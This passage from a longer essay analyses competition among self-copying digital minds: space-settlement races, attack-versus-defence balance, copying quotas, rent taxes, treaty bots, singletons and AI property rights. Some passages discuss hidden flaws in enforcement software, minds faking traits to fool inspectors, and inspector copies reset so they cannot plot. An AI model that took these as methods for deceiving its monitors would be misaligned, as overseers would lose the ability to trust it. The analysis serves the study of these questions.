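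In an infinite universe, even that handicap would eventually be decisive. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race to expand will end, and a patient civilisation knows roughly when it can stop. It still needs the self-control to wait, and its instructions must survive unchanged for billions of years.

Selection also needs many generations, and there may be few. Sandberg (2018) points out in *Space races* that Hanson's colonists move in short hops, whereas an advanced civilisation might send probes directly to distant galaxies and need only a few generations to settle everything. A slightly faster type would then have few generations in which to replace the rest.

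The race could still waste resources if both sides felt forced to put everything into speed. With perfect engines, a civilisation that turns half its mass into energy can launch the other half at 87 per cent of the speed of light. Launching the same probes at 99.5 per cent takes nine times as much fuel, and at 99.995 per cent it takes 99 times as much. Over a billion light years, the probes at 99.995 per cent would arrive five million years before those at 99.5 per cent. Diminishing returns are not enough to stop the race if the first to arrive takes everything.

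Physical hazards may stop the race for faster probes. At very high speeds, a dust grain can hit with enough energy to destroy a probe, and the thin gas between stars strikes it as radiation. Once both sides have reached the highest speed their probes can survive, more fuel does not help. Reaching that limit may also take few resources compared with those to be gained. Sandberg calculates that the mass and energy of one solar system could send more than 10^16 tonnes of probes to each of ten billion stars at about 96 per cent of light speed.

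A side that wants to go faster can first collect fuel nearby. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources takes 240 years to reach a target 200 light years away. Its poorer rival would need 361 years if it went directly, but can arrive in 214 if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for the final trip. The richer group could do the same. Because the volume within reach grows as the cube of the radius, a civilisation can fuel even extreme speeds by harvesting a region that is tiny compared with everything it hopes to settle. Sandberg concludes that the race for speed would use only a very small part of the available resources.

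Wei Dai, who is more worried, argued in 2026 in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* that settling space is more like a tragedy of the commons, where everyone overuses a shared resource, than like dividing a fixed pie. One commenter thought this possible but pretty unlikely, because few actors would value growth for its own sake and the others could easily negotiate. Wei Dai asked why it would be unlikely if burning more resources wins a larger share.

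A simple contest illustrates the worry. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, and each one's share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total effort. If player A spends a and player B spends b, A ends up with

0.5 − a + a/(a + b).

A gains from spending more until b/(a + b)² = 1, where a and b are the amounts A and B spend. B is in the same position, so each spends 0.25 galaxies, half of what it started with. They then split the second galaxy equally, as they would have if neither had spent anything, so each ends up with 0.75 galaxies instead of 1.

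The losses grow with the number of rivals. If ten players each own a tenth of the first galaxy, then by the same calculation each spends 0.09 galaxies, and together they use up 90 per cent of it. Each finishes with 0.11 galaxies instead of the 0.2 they could have had by agreement.

Negotiation could avoid this waste and still leave good minds worse off. A player that does not mind destroying the galaxy can get a larger share of resources by threatening to do so, and a player that cares about the inhabitants cannot credibly make the same threat. The strategy-stealing assumption therefore fails here, even though both sides plan ahead and have equal resources.

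The contest depends on extra effort always winning extra territory. Sandberg's analysis suggests that if speed alone decides who gets a galaxy, extra effort stops helping once everyone flies at maximum speed. It may still help if rivals can send more probes, escort them with warships and fight over each star. Sandberg similarly acknowledges that a side that can't fly any faster may still launch many risky probes in the hope that some succeed.

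Neither of Hanson's papers estimates what fraction of all resources the race would burn. The fraction could be tiny, since a star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, and colonists who used all its light during a race of 100,000 years would take a hundred-thousandth of its lifetime output. They could burn far more if they knew how to turn a whole star into energy quickly. Based on the physics available so far, the race seems likely to waste a lot in absolute terms but unlikely to burn most of the universe, though nobody has worked out the effects of fighting.

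### When everything within reach has an owner

The race for unclaimed territory has to stop when none is left. Whether competition stops as well depends mainly on whether attackers can take what others own. Sandberg assumes that they cannot, because a defender could destroy its own resources rather than surrender them, and the attacker would spend resources on the invasion and gain nothing. If so, a lineage can stop growing without losing anything. Assadi lists a strong advantage for defenders among the conditions that could stop competitive pressure.

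Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that the original owners of star systems could keep them indefinitely if defenders have a strong advantage. They might trade or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

Endless competition between powers requires a balance between attack and defence in which every power is vulnerable but none can conquer the rest. If defence is easy, owners can safely choose leisure, and Bostrom's argument that rivals outgrow any power that relaxes loses much of its force, because the rivals have nothing left to grow into. If attack is easy, one power may eventually conquer the others. That balance between attack and defence may last a long time, as it did among the states of Europe for several centuries, but to be permanent it would have to survive every change in weapons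 and alliances.

Wei Dai notes that black holes might make resources more valuable in larger amounts, because a black hole's capacity to absorb waste entropy grows with the square of its mass. Two owners with one unit of mass each would have a combined capacity of 2, while a single owner of both units would have 4. This would give peaceful neighbours a reason to pool their mass and hostile ones a stronger reason to fight.

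The expansion of the universe would eventually end competition between distant regions. According to Sandberg, clusters of galaxies that gravity does not hold together will lose all contact after about a hundred billion years, and from then on no cluster can threaten or outcompete another. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* argues that distance also makes a single government of everything impossible.

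Malthusian wages could continue inside each territory. An owner with a perfectly secure star system might live on rent by leasing hardware to anyone who pays and letting tenants copy themselves freely. The tenants would be as poor as the landless minds in the economic models. But competition would no longer force the owner to keep this arrangement, so it would last only as long as the owner allowed it.

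### Losses that would outlast the competition

Ending competition would not reverse its effects. A colony that burned a star's fuel to arrive slightly sooner could not get the fuel back. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that arms races sharply reduce how efficiently civilisations use resources, and that an expansionist civilisation would leave a largely exhausted region behind its advancing front. The claim about arms races is convincing, but the claim about the exhausted region is less certain, since most slow-burning resources remain untouched in Hanson's model.

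Using resources early may be wasteful even when nobody fights over them. A computer needs less energy for each step when its surroundings are colder, and the universe is slowly cooling. Sandberg cites earlier work in which using resources too soon can reduce the computation they yield by a factor of 10^30. If that is even roughly right, a civilisation could lose nearly all the value of its territory by using its resources too early.

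Unlike most extinct species, a kind of digital mind that died out could be brought back if someone had kept a copy. A mind that loves music could spend a million years in storage and be run again unchanged. If each archive has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed per century, a single archive has a half-life of about 6,900 years. If there are ten archives that fail independently, and the survivors replace any that are lost, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is 10^−20.

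Storing inactive minds would take few resources and would protect them against accidents. It would protect them less well against something that affected every copy at once, such as a war or a decision by all the owners to use the space for something else. Storage would preserve the possibility of running these minds, but they would live again only if someone wanted to run them, and by then selection may have removed everyone who would.

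Ownership could be harder to recover than the minds. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that several events fairly likely within our lifetimes, including widespread space settlement, AI-enforced institutions, and the first immortal beings, could have extremely persistent effects. An immortal owner never leaves an estate to heirs with different values, and AI enforcement of property law may never become lax.

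Even a short period of Malthusian competition could do permanent damage. Suppose eudaemonic agents own half of all wealth when the competition starts and only 1 per cent two years later, when the powers agree to stop fighting and divide the reachable stars according to wealth. Although the competition lasted only two years, the eudaemonic agents would have 1 per cent of the stars for as long as the agreement held. Their best hope of getting more would be for the new owners to give some back.

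## Whether coordination could prevent or end it

If somebody limited copying before the competition began, eudaemonic agents would not have to hope for gifts from the winners. In the economy with one unit of land, an output of L^0.5 and a subsistence cost of 0.1, four lineages might run one mind each and agree to stop there. The wage would then be 0.25, leaving each mind 0.15 after paying for its upkeep. Without the agreement, copying would continue until there were 25 minds and the wage only covered subsistence.

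The same 0.15 also gives each lineage a reason to cheat. If one lineage secretly runs a second mind, the wage falls to 0.224 and that lineage has 0.247 left over, while each of the others has 0.124. If all four run as many minds as suits them individually, they end up with about 19 minds in total and a wage of 0.114, which leaves each lineage with 0.068, less than it had under the quota.

Landowners would have their own reason to undermine the quota, because their rent is 2.5 with 25 minds but only 1 with four. The quota gives the workers 0.6 and costs the landowners 1.5, and the landowners could spend part of that difference on lobbying against it or hiding unlicensed copies.

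Instead of limiting numbers, a government could divide the rent equally among all minds. But if every new copy gets a share, copying continues until there are 100 minds at subsistence, as it did when every copy received a share of the land. Without the dividend, 25 minds produced 2.5 more than they needed to stay alive. The 100 minds produce twice as much in total but need all of it, so the dividend leaves no surplus to share. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal basic income would require limits on the reproduction of digital minds in the short run, whereas for humans the problem arises only in the very long run.

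### Why Bostrom thinks it takes a singleton

Bostrom considers two ways to keep eudaemonic agents from being outcompeted. One is to prevent their rivals from arising. He rejects this as a complete solution because some people alive today already have the values of such rivals, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. The other is to change which traits give a competitive advantage. Bostrom answers the possible objection that this props up the weak by arguing that laws and institutions always help determine which types succeed.

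The crudest measure Bostrom considers is a ban on outsourcing one's thinking to specialised modules. A ban would be expensive, because modules may be the most efficient way to do many jobs. A tax would preserve outsourcing where it brings the greatest returns, and the revenue could subsidise minds that keep their enjoyment and consciousness. He would reserve outright bans for the most dangerous types of outsourcing.

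He does not want to eliminate every mind that lacks these qualities. Suppose eudaemonic agents own 60 of the world's 100 units of wealth, and unconscious robots then raise the total to 1,000. If the eudaemonic agents end up with a tenth of the new total, their share has fallen from 60% to 10%, but their wealth has grown from 60 units to 100. They need protection only from rivals that would reduce their wealth.

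A weakness of this kind of subsidy is that it requires a way to recognise which minds qualify. Theories of consciousness differ on which systems are conscious, and a lineage would have a reason to fake enjoyment of music if doing so earned it money. Inspectors who could read a mind's internal workings might catch some of the pretenders, but they would still need to know which of those workings indicate consciousness.

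Even a well-designed policy would face competition from abroad. Suppose two countries each have one unit of land. One keeps its quota of four minds, produces 2 units of output, and has 1.6 left after their upkeep. The other allows free copying, produces 5, and has 2.5 left, so it can put about 56% more into factories or weapons each year. Bostrom thinks only a singleton could maintain such a quota for long, because it has no outside competitor to overtake it.

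Shulman (2010) makes the time pressure more concrete in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. Economies of emulations might double every few weeks, so a country that allowed more productive kinds of emulation could soon outweigh those that did not. If two economies start at the same size and one doubles every four weeks while the other doubles every five, the faster one is about six times as large after a year.

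Bostrom's argument is strongest against rules that reduce output. A country that let all 25 minds work, taxed the rent and spent it on concerts would produce as much as its rival, and in an emergency it could spend the money on defence instead. It would still fall behind a rival that reinvested everything, but the less growth it gave up, the more slowly it would fall behind, and a small gap in growth could take a very long time to matter.

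### Three ways out of competition

Assadi agrees that a world government could stop unwanted competition, but adds that strong coordination among many independent powers or a strong advantage for defenders could also stop it. The worry is an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

There has never been a world government, only many competing powers so far. Assadi does note a long trend towards larger units, from single cells to animal societies and from small bands to superpowers, and Bostrom thinks the trend in human politics leads logically to a singleton. International bodies mostly lack force of their own. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds to be seeking weapons.

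Conquest is another route to a world government. Assadi points out that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and that a similar jump could take a country from 15 per cent today to 95. Even then, a small power with the right weapons might hold out. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. A world government would also have to last, because even one that dissolved after a million years would have controlled only a small part of the future.

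Coordination without a government has succeeded on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of fishing licences and divided their waters into numbered places. Each licensed fisher drew a place by lot and moved one place along every day, so everybody had a turn at the good ones. The fishers monitored one another, and no outside authority enforced the rules. Assadi takes the case from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. On a global scale, countries agreed to limit CFCs because these chemicals damaged the ozone layer.

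A licence to copy is similar to a licence to fish, but the fishers had two advantages. They would notice an intruder when they arrived at their assigned places, whereas a server full of illegal copies looks like any other server. An illegal copy can also make further copies, while a fisher who cheated only caught some extra fish. If a hidden population doubled every month, one mind would become 4,096 within a year.

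Hanson argued in 1994 that without a world government or strong agreements between countries, a ban on uploads would only delay them until some country developed them. Even under a world government, he added, people might copy minds in secret and use cryptography to hide them. Thieves could do the same with a stolen mind, so an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of enslaved copies.

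Hidden minds still need computers and electricity, which are harder to hide than software. Bostrom and Shulman therefore argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could run a digital mind, including privately owned computers. To reduce the loss of privacy, they suggest that the inspector could itself be a digital mind with published source code. It would examine everything on a machine, report only whether it found a crime, and then discard its memory of the visit.

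### Making a promise hold

Inspection deters cheating only if cheats lose something when caught. A copy on a subsistence wage could not pay a fine, so the penalty would have to fall on its lineage or on the owner of its hardware. Assadi mentions a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues for climate treaties, in which each country deposits money in advance and forfeits it if it breaks the agreement. In the quota example, a lineage that runs a second mind gains about 0.1 a year. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten each year, the deposit would have to be about 1, more than six years of a lineage's surplus under the quota, to make cheating unprofitable.

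Rivals might also build a "treaty bot", a machine that enforces their agreement without taking further orders from either side. Each side would have to trust that the other had not hidden a flaw in it. A 2015 programming contest suggests how hard this can be. Contestants had to write software that looked honest but would let a country cheat in a nuclear disarmament inspection. The winning program made an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead, so a country could have received credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

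Bostrom and Shulman propose that the less skilled side design the bot that enforces a treaty and the more skilled side inspect it, because the designer is then unlikely to slip anything past the inspector. This works only if the less skilled side can build a good enough bot, and many treaties would need one with at least human-level intelligence. They also think AI may help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them. A party can still hold out for a larger share or threaten to wreck the deal, and a machine that reliably carries out promises can also carry out threats.

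Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly because they could read one another's code. Assadi is not persuaded, because if future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more about one another's intentions from code than we learn about other people's from a brain scan. Technology might favour deception over openness. Better coordination can also work against the public. Bostrom and Shulman warn that firms could use it to form cartels and jointly resist regulation. A cartel of lineages might keep its own wages high while blocking any wider limit on copying.

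### Safety behind a strong defence

If defenders have a large enough advantage, a community can ignore its rivals and live as it likes without a treaty. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. The farmers who displaced foragers elsewhere could not reach the most isolated islanders until ships improved. Some Andamanese still live by hunting and gathering.

The islanders were safe only until the technology changed, so their example is better evidence that protection can last a long time than that it can be permanent. Distance between stars might protect a community for much longer, but a safe border does not help poor tenants whose ruler allows unrestricted copying.

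Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound. The chance of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where the second and third probabilities assume that the earlier conditions have already failed. With values of 70, 60 and 50 per cent, the bound is 21 per cent. The formula assumes that competition always prevails when all three are missing. It is only a lower bound because a world government, for example, might exist and do nothing about copying.

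Assadi concludes that dismissing the danger requires being very confident about at least one of the conditions. This is a slight overstatement, since the bound would be only 0.8 per cent if each condition had a one in five chance of failing, even after the earlier ones had failed. But the failures are probably correlated. Mutual distrust or secret copying could prevent a world government and also ruin a treaty, so someone who thinks each condition is likely to hold on its own should be much less confident that another will hold once one has failed.

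### Races that nobody wants and rivals who want to race

Even a perfectly enforceable agreement is useful only to parties that want one, so Carlsmith separates two kinds of competition. In the first, everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. For example, two states that fear each other build large arsenals, although both would rather keep small ones and spend the savings on something else. Nobody wants these races to continue, so Carlsmith is optimistic that better means of coordination would end many of them.

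The second kind involves a power maximiser, which does not regret building weapons or burning fuel to expand faster, so it gains nothing from a promise that everybody will stop. If its rivals pay it to slow down, it can invest the payment in further growth.

In the quota example, suppose one lineage owns all the land and wants as many copies as possible. Unlike ordinary lineages, which stop copying when it no longer pays, this one continues until it runs out of resources. It can spend its rent on keeping copies alive after the wage has fallen below 0.1, the amount a mind without land needs to live. It can support 100 minds this way, and the wage is then 0.05.

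Others would therefore have to prevent such minds from arising or keep them too weak to dominate. Carlsmith lists possible measures, including a prohibition on creating them and limits on reproduction, military build-up and settling space. He finds these measures frightening and compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. It would also be hard to decide which minds to restrict, because competition can gradually turn something that minds want as a means, such as money, into something they want for itself. A law against complete power maximisers would not cover a lineage that is still partway through this change.

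Agreement may be of some use even with a power maximiser. A power maximiser wants to grow, so it has reason to avoid a war that would destroy it. If the other powers can credibly threaten such a war, it may keep to an agreed border for as long as the threat lasts. Unlike a treaty between rivals who all dislike the race, this arrangement would collapse as soon as the power maximiser expected to win a war.

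### Lineages that act as one

Shulman argues that copying could help solve the overpopulation it causes. He expects competition to favour *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group can save a worker at its most alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this practice could make emulations several times as productive at tasks that take less than an hour, but a worker who feared deletion would resist it.

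Members of a lineage who share the same stable goals can also agree to keep their numbers low without help from the law, which lets the lineage recover what it spent on training them. But this fails if only one lineage limits its numbers when several lineages offer the same skill.

Superorganisms might solve that problem by policing one another. Shulman imagines a treaty between two states, each with a government staffed by copies from a different lineage. Joint inspection teams would contain copies from both lineages, and each member could raise the alarm independently. Inspectors could send only short, public messages, which would leave little room for secret codes. After each tour, the states would restore the inspectors from an earlier backup so that they could not use what they had learned to plan an attack. More lineages could join until the treaty covered the world and amounted to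 a singleton.

The same loyalty could make superorganisms more dangerous to everyone else. Shulman considers a surprise attack that would destroy the enemy but kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own population. Self-interested individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism could replace its losses on captured hardware, so it might regard them as routine. Bostrom and Shulman note that threatening to punish individuals would not deter such minds, and that a law might have to target the group's goals or the people who created it.

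In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that loyalty has always been easier on a small scale. Families and teams share values more closely than nations do, even though large groups would gain a lot from unity. He adds that a lineage that constantly restores its workers from one saved state would innovate less, because there may be no easy way to merge what different copies have learned on different jobs. Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits with smaller drawbacks. For example, an em (a brain emulation) could agree before copying itself that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

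Hanson's objection is convincing against one set of values spreading through the whole economy. It is weaker against joint inspection, which requires the lineages to share only a wish to keep the treaty. Inspectors who check for illegal copies do a repetitive job, so little would be lost by restoring them to a saved state. Hanson prefers contracts under which a copy knows in advance what its life will be like, but these would not raise wages, and the copy may still live at subsistence level.

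### Owning part of the economy

A society that could not limit the number of minds might still decide who owns the things that become scarce. Hanson advised politicians who felt forced to act to tax uploads and their copies rather than ban them, and to give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose from the change. Suppose the government in the worked economy charges each mind 0.025 a year. Copying now stops at 16 minds, when the wage is 0.125, and the government collects 0.4 a year. The tax limits numbers and helps whoever receives the money, but each mind keeps 0.1 after tax and is no better off than before. Hanson acknowledged that, counted per copy, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

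If the revenue were divided among all minds, including new ones, each copy would get back the 0.025 it had paid, and copying would resume until there were 25 minds again. To prevent this, the revenue would have to go to a fixed list of people or minds, or to something other than the minds' incomes.

A tax on rent distorts the economy less than the charge on copies does. Landowners cannot respond by making less land, so a tax that takes half of their 2.5 in rent leaves 25 minds working and output at 5, while the charge on copies lowers output to 4. Minds can also move over a network to a country that does not tax them, but land and sunlight cannot. However, a rent tax creates the same problem as the dividend if every new copy is entitled to a share of the proceeds.

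Suppose the 25 existing minds share all the rent, and copies made later have no claim to it. If engineers halve the subsistence cost to 0.05, another 75 minds join the economy, and the wage falls to 0.05. Each of the original 25 now receives that wage plus 0.2 in rent, five times what it needs, so ownership protects them from the falling wage. The other 75 receive only the wage, which just covers their upkeep.

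The second group could outvote the first by three to one. If it votes to share the rent equally, everyone receives 0.1 in total, which is twice the new subsistence cost, and copying resumes until nobody has anything to spare. Bostrom and Shulman say that if anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either regulate their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote. They suggest the law could limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if those copies matter morally as much as anybody else. That would remove one incentive to make them, but it would also punish minds that had no say in how they were created.

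Some supporters of legal freedom for AIs argue that even unlimited copying of AIs would enrich humans. New workers bring inventions, larger markets and more opportunities for trade, so humans could become much richer while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. They also argue that firm property rights restrain copying, because scarce resources become expensive as the population grows.

The worked economy partly supports this. Humans who own the land receive 2.5 in rent with free copying but only 1 under the quota. Rising prices do stop the copying, but only after the minds' wages have fallen to subsistence, and only if whoever makes a copy pays its full costs. If each new copy can claim a dividend or public services, its creator passes part of the cost to everyone else. Humans who were rich but had lost all political power might also object to depending forever on the goodwill of others.

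Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, support property rights for AIs for a different reason. They argue that under present law, people and highly capable AI systems with conflicting goals could come to violence. In their game-theoretic models, each side's best strategy is to destroy or permanently disempower the other, even though the conflict would badly harm both. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Both sides could then make many small, profitable deals and would have something to lose by fighting.

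Giving AIs these rights might prevent a war, but the AIs could still be poor, like the "emancipated but broke" machines in Korinek's model, unless they owned land or something limited copying. Bostrom and Shulman take a similar view of rights in general, and think freedom of reproduction in particular needs adapting to minds that can reproduce on an industrial scale.

Countries may well disagree about such rules. Brakel (2026) reports in *Should AIs be people too?* that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined the idea of "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June 2026. The idea is far from being law, but a country that let AIs own property and copy themselves could attract AIs that other countries restricted, which is the kind of defection Hanson had in mind.

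Another approach is to set aside a small share for humans at the start. Bostrom and Shulman compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds that benefit more from each unit, and giving humans 0.01 per cent and those digital minds the rest. They think most people would find the third option nearly as good as the first, because the economy would be so large. If it were a million times the size of today's, 0.01 per cent would be a hundred times everything humanity now produces. The arrangement is attractive as long as the stronger party keeps to it, which again requires some means of enforcement.

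### Before the equilibrium and inside it

Most of these measures would be easier before wages reached subsistence. The lineage that spends money on music could defend a limit on copying while it still owned half of all wealth. Later it would have to persuade rivals who own nearly everything and don't care about music.

Reducing a population is also harder than preventing it from growing. Going from 25 minds back to four would require deleting or pausing 21 of them. A gentler policy would be to stop replacing worn-out hardware. If a tenth of the machines failed each year, this would take about 17 years, during which the minds would need a fair way to decide who ran on the remaining machines. The workers could not pay for the reduction because they have nothing to spare. Landowners could, but they receive the most rent when copying is unrestricted.

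Minds inside the equilibrium might do better than this suggests, because they would know how bad their situation was, whereas people today can only guess. They might also have the inspection methods that Shulman describes. He thinks it plausible that emulations would try to create a singleton to escape unrestrained competition, provided they could do so before they scattered through space. But he fears that evolution would have given them quite inhuman values by then. He therefore recommends choosing and testing the first emulations carefully, so that a later agreement would be among minds with decent values.

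Coordination can start early without delaying the technology. Hanson argued against delay because computers would keep improving in the meantime. The first few uploads could then copy themselves more cheaply and run faster, so they might fill nearly every job before anyone else could compete. The change would also be more abrupt, with a greater risk of war. These are good reasons to prepare inspections and ownership rules in advance, but they are not reasons to oppose limits on copying once uploads exist.

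Assadi raises a more general doubt about early action. People who worry about an evolutionary future believe that competition often overrides what anyone chooses, so they should also doubt that their own choices can stop it. This is a good reason not to be confident, though the success of the Alanya fishers and the limits on CFCs show that people can sometimes restrain competition.

### What control could cost

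Any power able to stop illegal copying everywhere could do much more than that. Shulman points out that a government could restore its police to the same loyal state every day and employ one for each resident. It could use them to protect a liberal constitution or impose a permanent tyranny. Bostrom and Shulman add that despots with such tools would have less need to satisfy the public or even their own elites.

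Competition between states gives people a chance to leave and rulers a reason to fear falling behind. Assadi quotes Caplan's argument that a worldwide totalitarian state would remove both. Its rulers would see no better way of life elsewhere, and they could let the economy stagnate without any rival overtaking them. Stagnation might even keep them in power, because it is easier to forbid all change than to work out which changes are dangerous. Hanson, whom Assadi cites, suggests that a world government might also slowly decay for lack of competition, as firms and legal systems seem to.

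Whether control is worth this risk depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose unchecked competition has a 20 per cent chance of ruining the future permanently. If a world government would reduce that to 5 per cent but add a 10 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, the total risk would fall only to 15 per cent. If the chance of tyranny were 20 per cent, the total would rise to 25 per cent. Assadi suggests that coordination among many powers may be more promising than a single government. It would leave somewhere to flee to, but it would be less able to contain a power maximiser.

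Bostrom, who shares the worry about permanent oppression, replies that a singleton could be quite minimal. It could leave most of life alone and permit experiments, because it could still step in if one went wrong. This makes it less dangerous to be too permissive at first, but the singleton's own basic laws could still be mistaken, and it could defend them too well. For instance, a law that protected the wrong kind of mind might fill the universe with subsidised machines that feel nothing.

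Bostrom and Shulman recommend avoiding too many permanent choices early on, especially any that would remove the desire to reverse them. A limit on copying looks fairly safe by this standard. If it proves too strict, more copies can start within minutes, whereas a population that has grown too large is very hard to shrink. But the lineages with licences would profit from keeping the limit strict, and would probably find reasons to object to raising it. In the worked economy, raising the quota from four minds to 16 would cut what each original mind has left after upkeep from 0.15 to 0.025.
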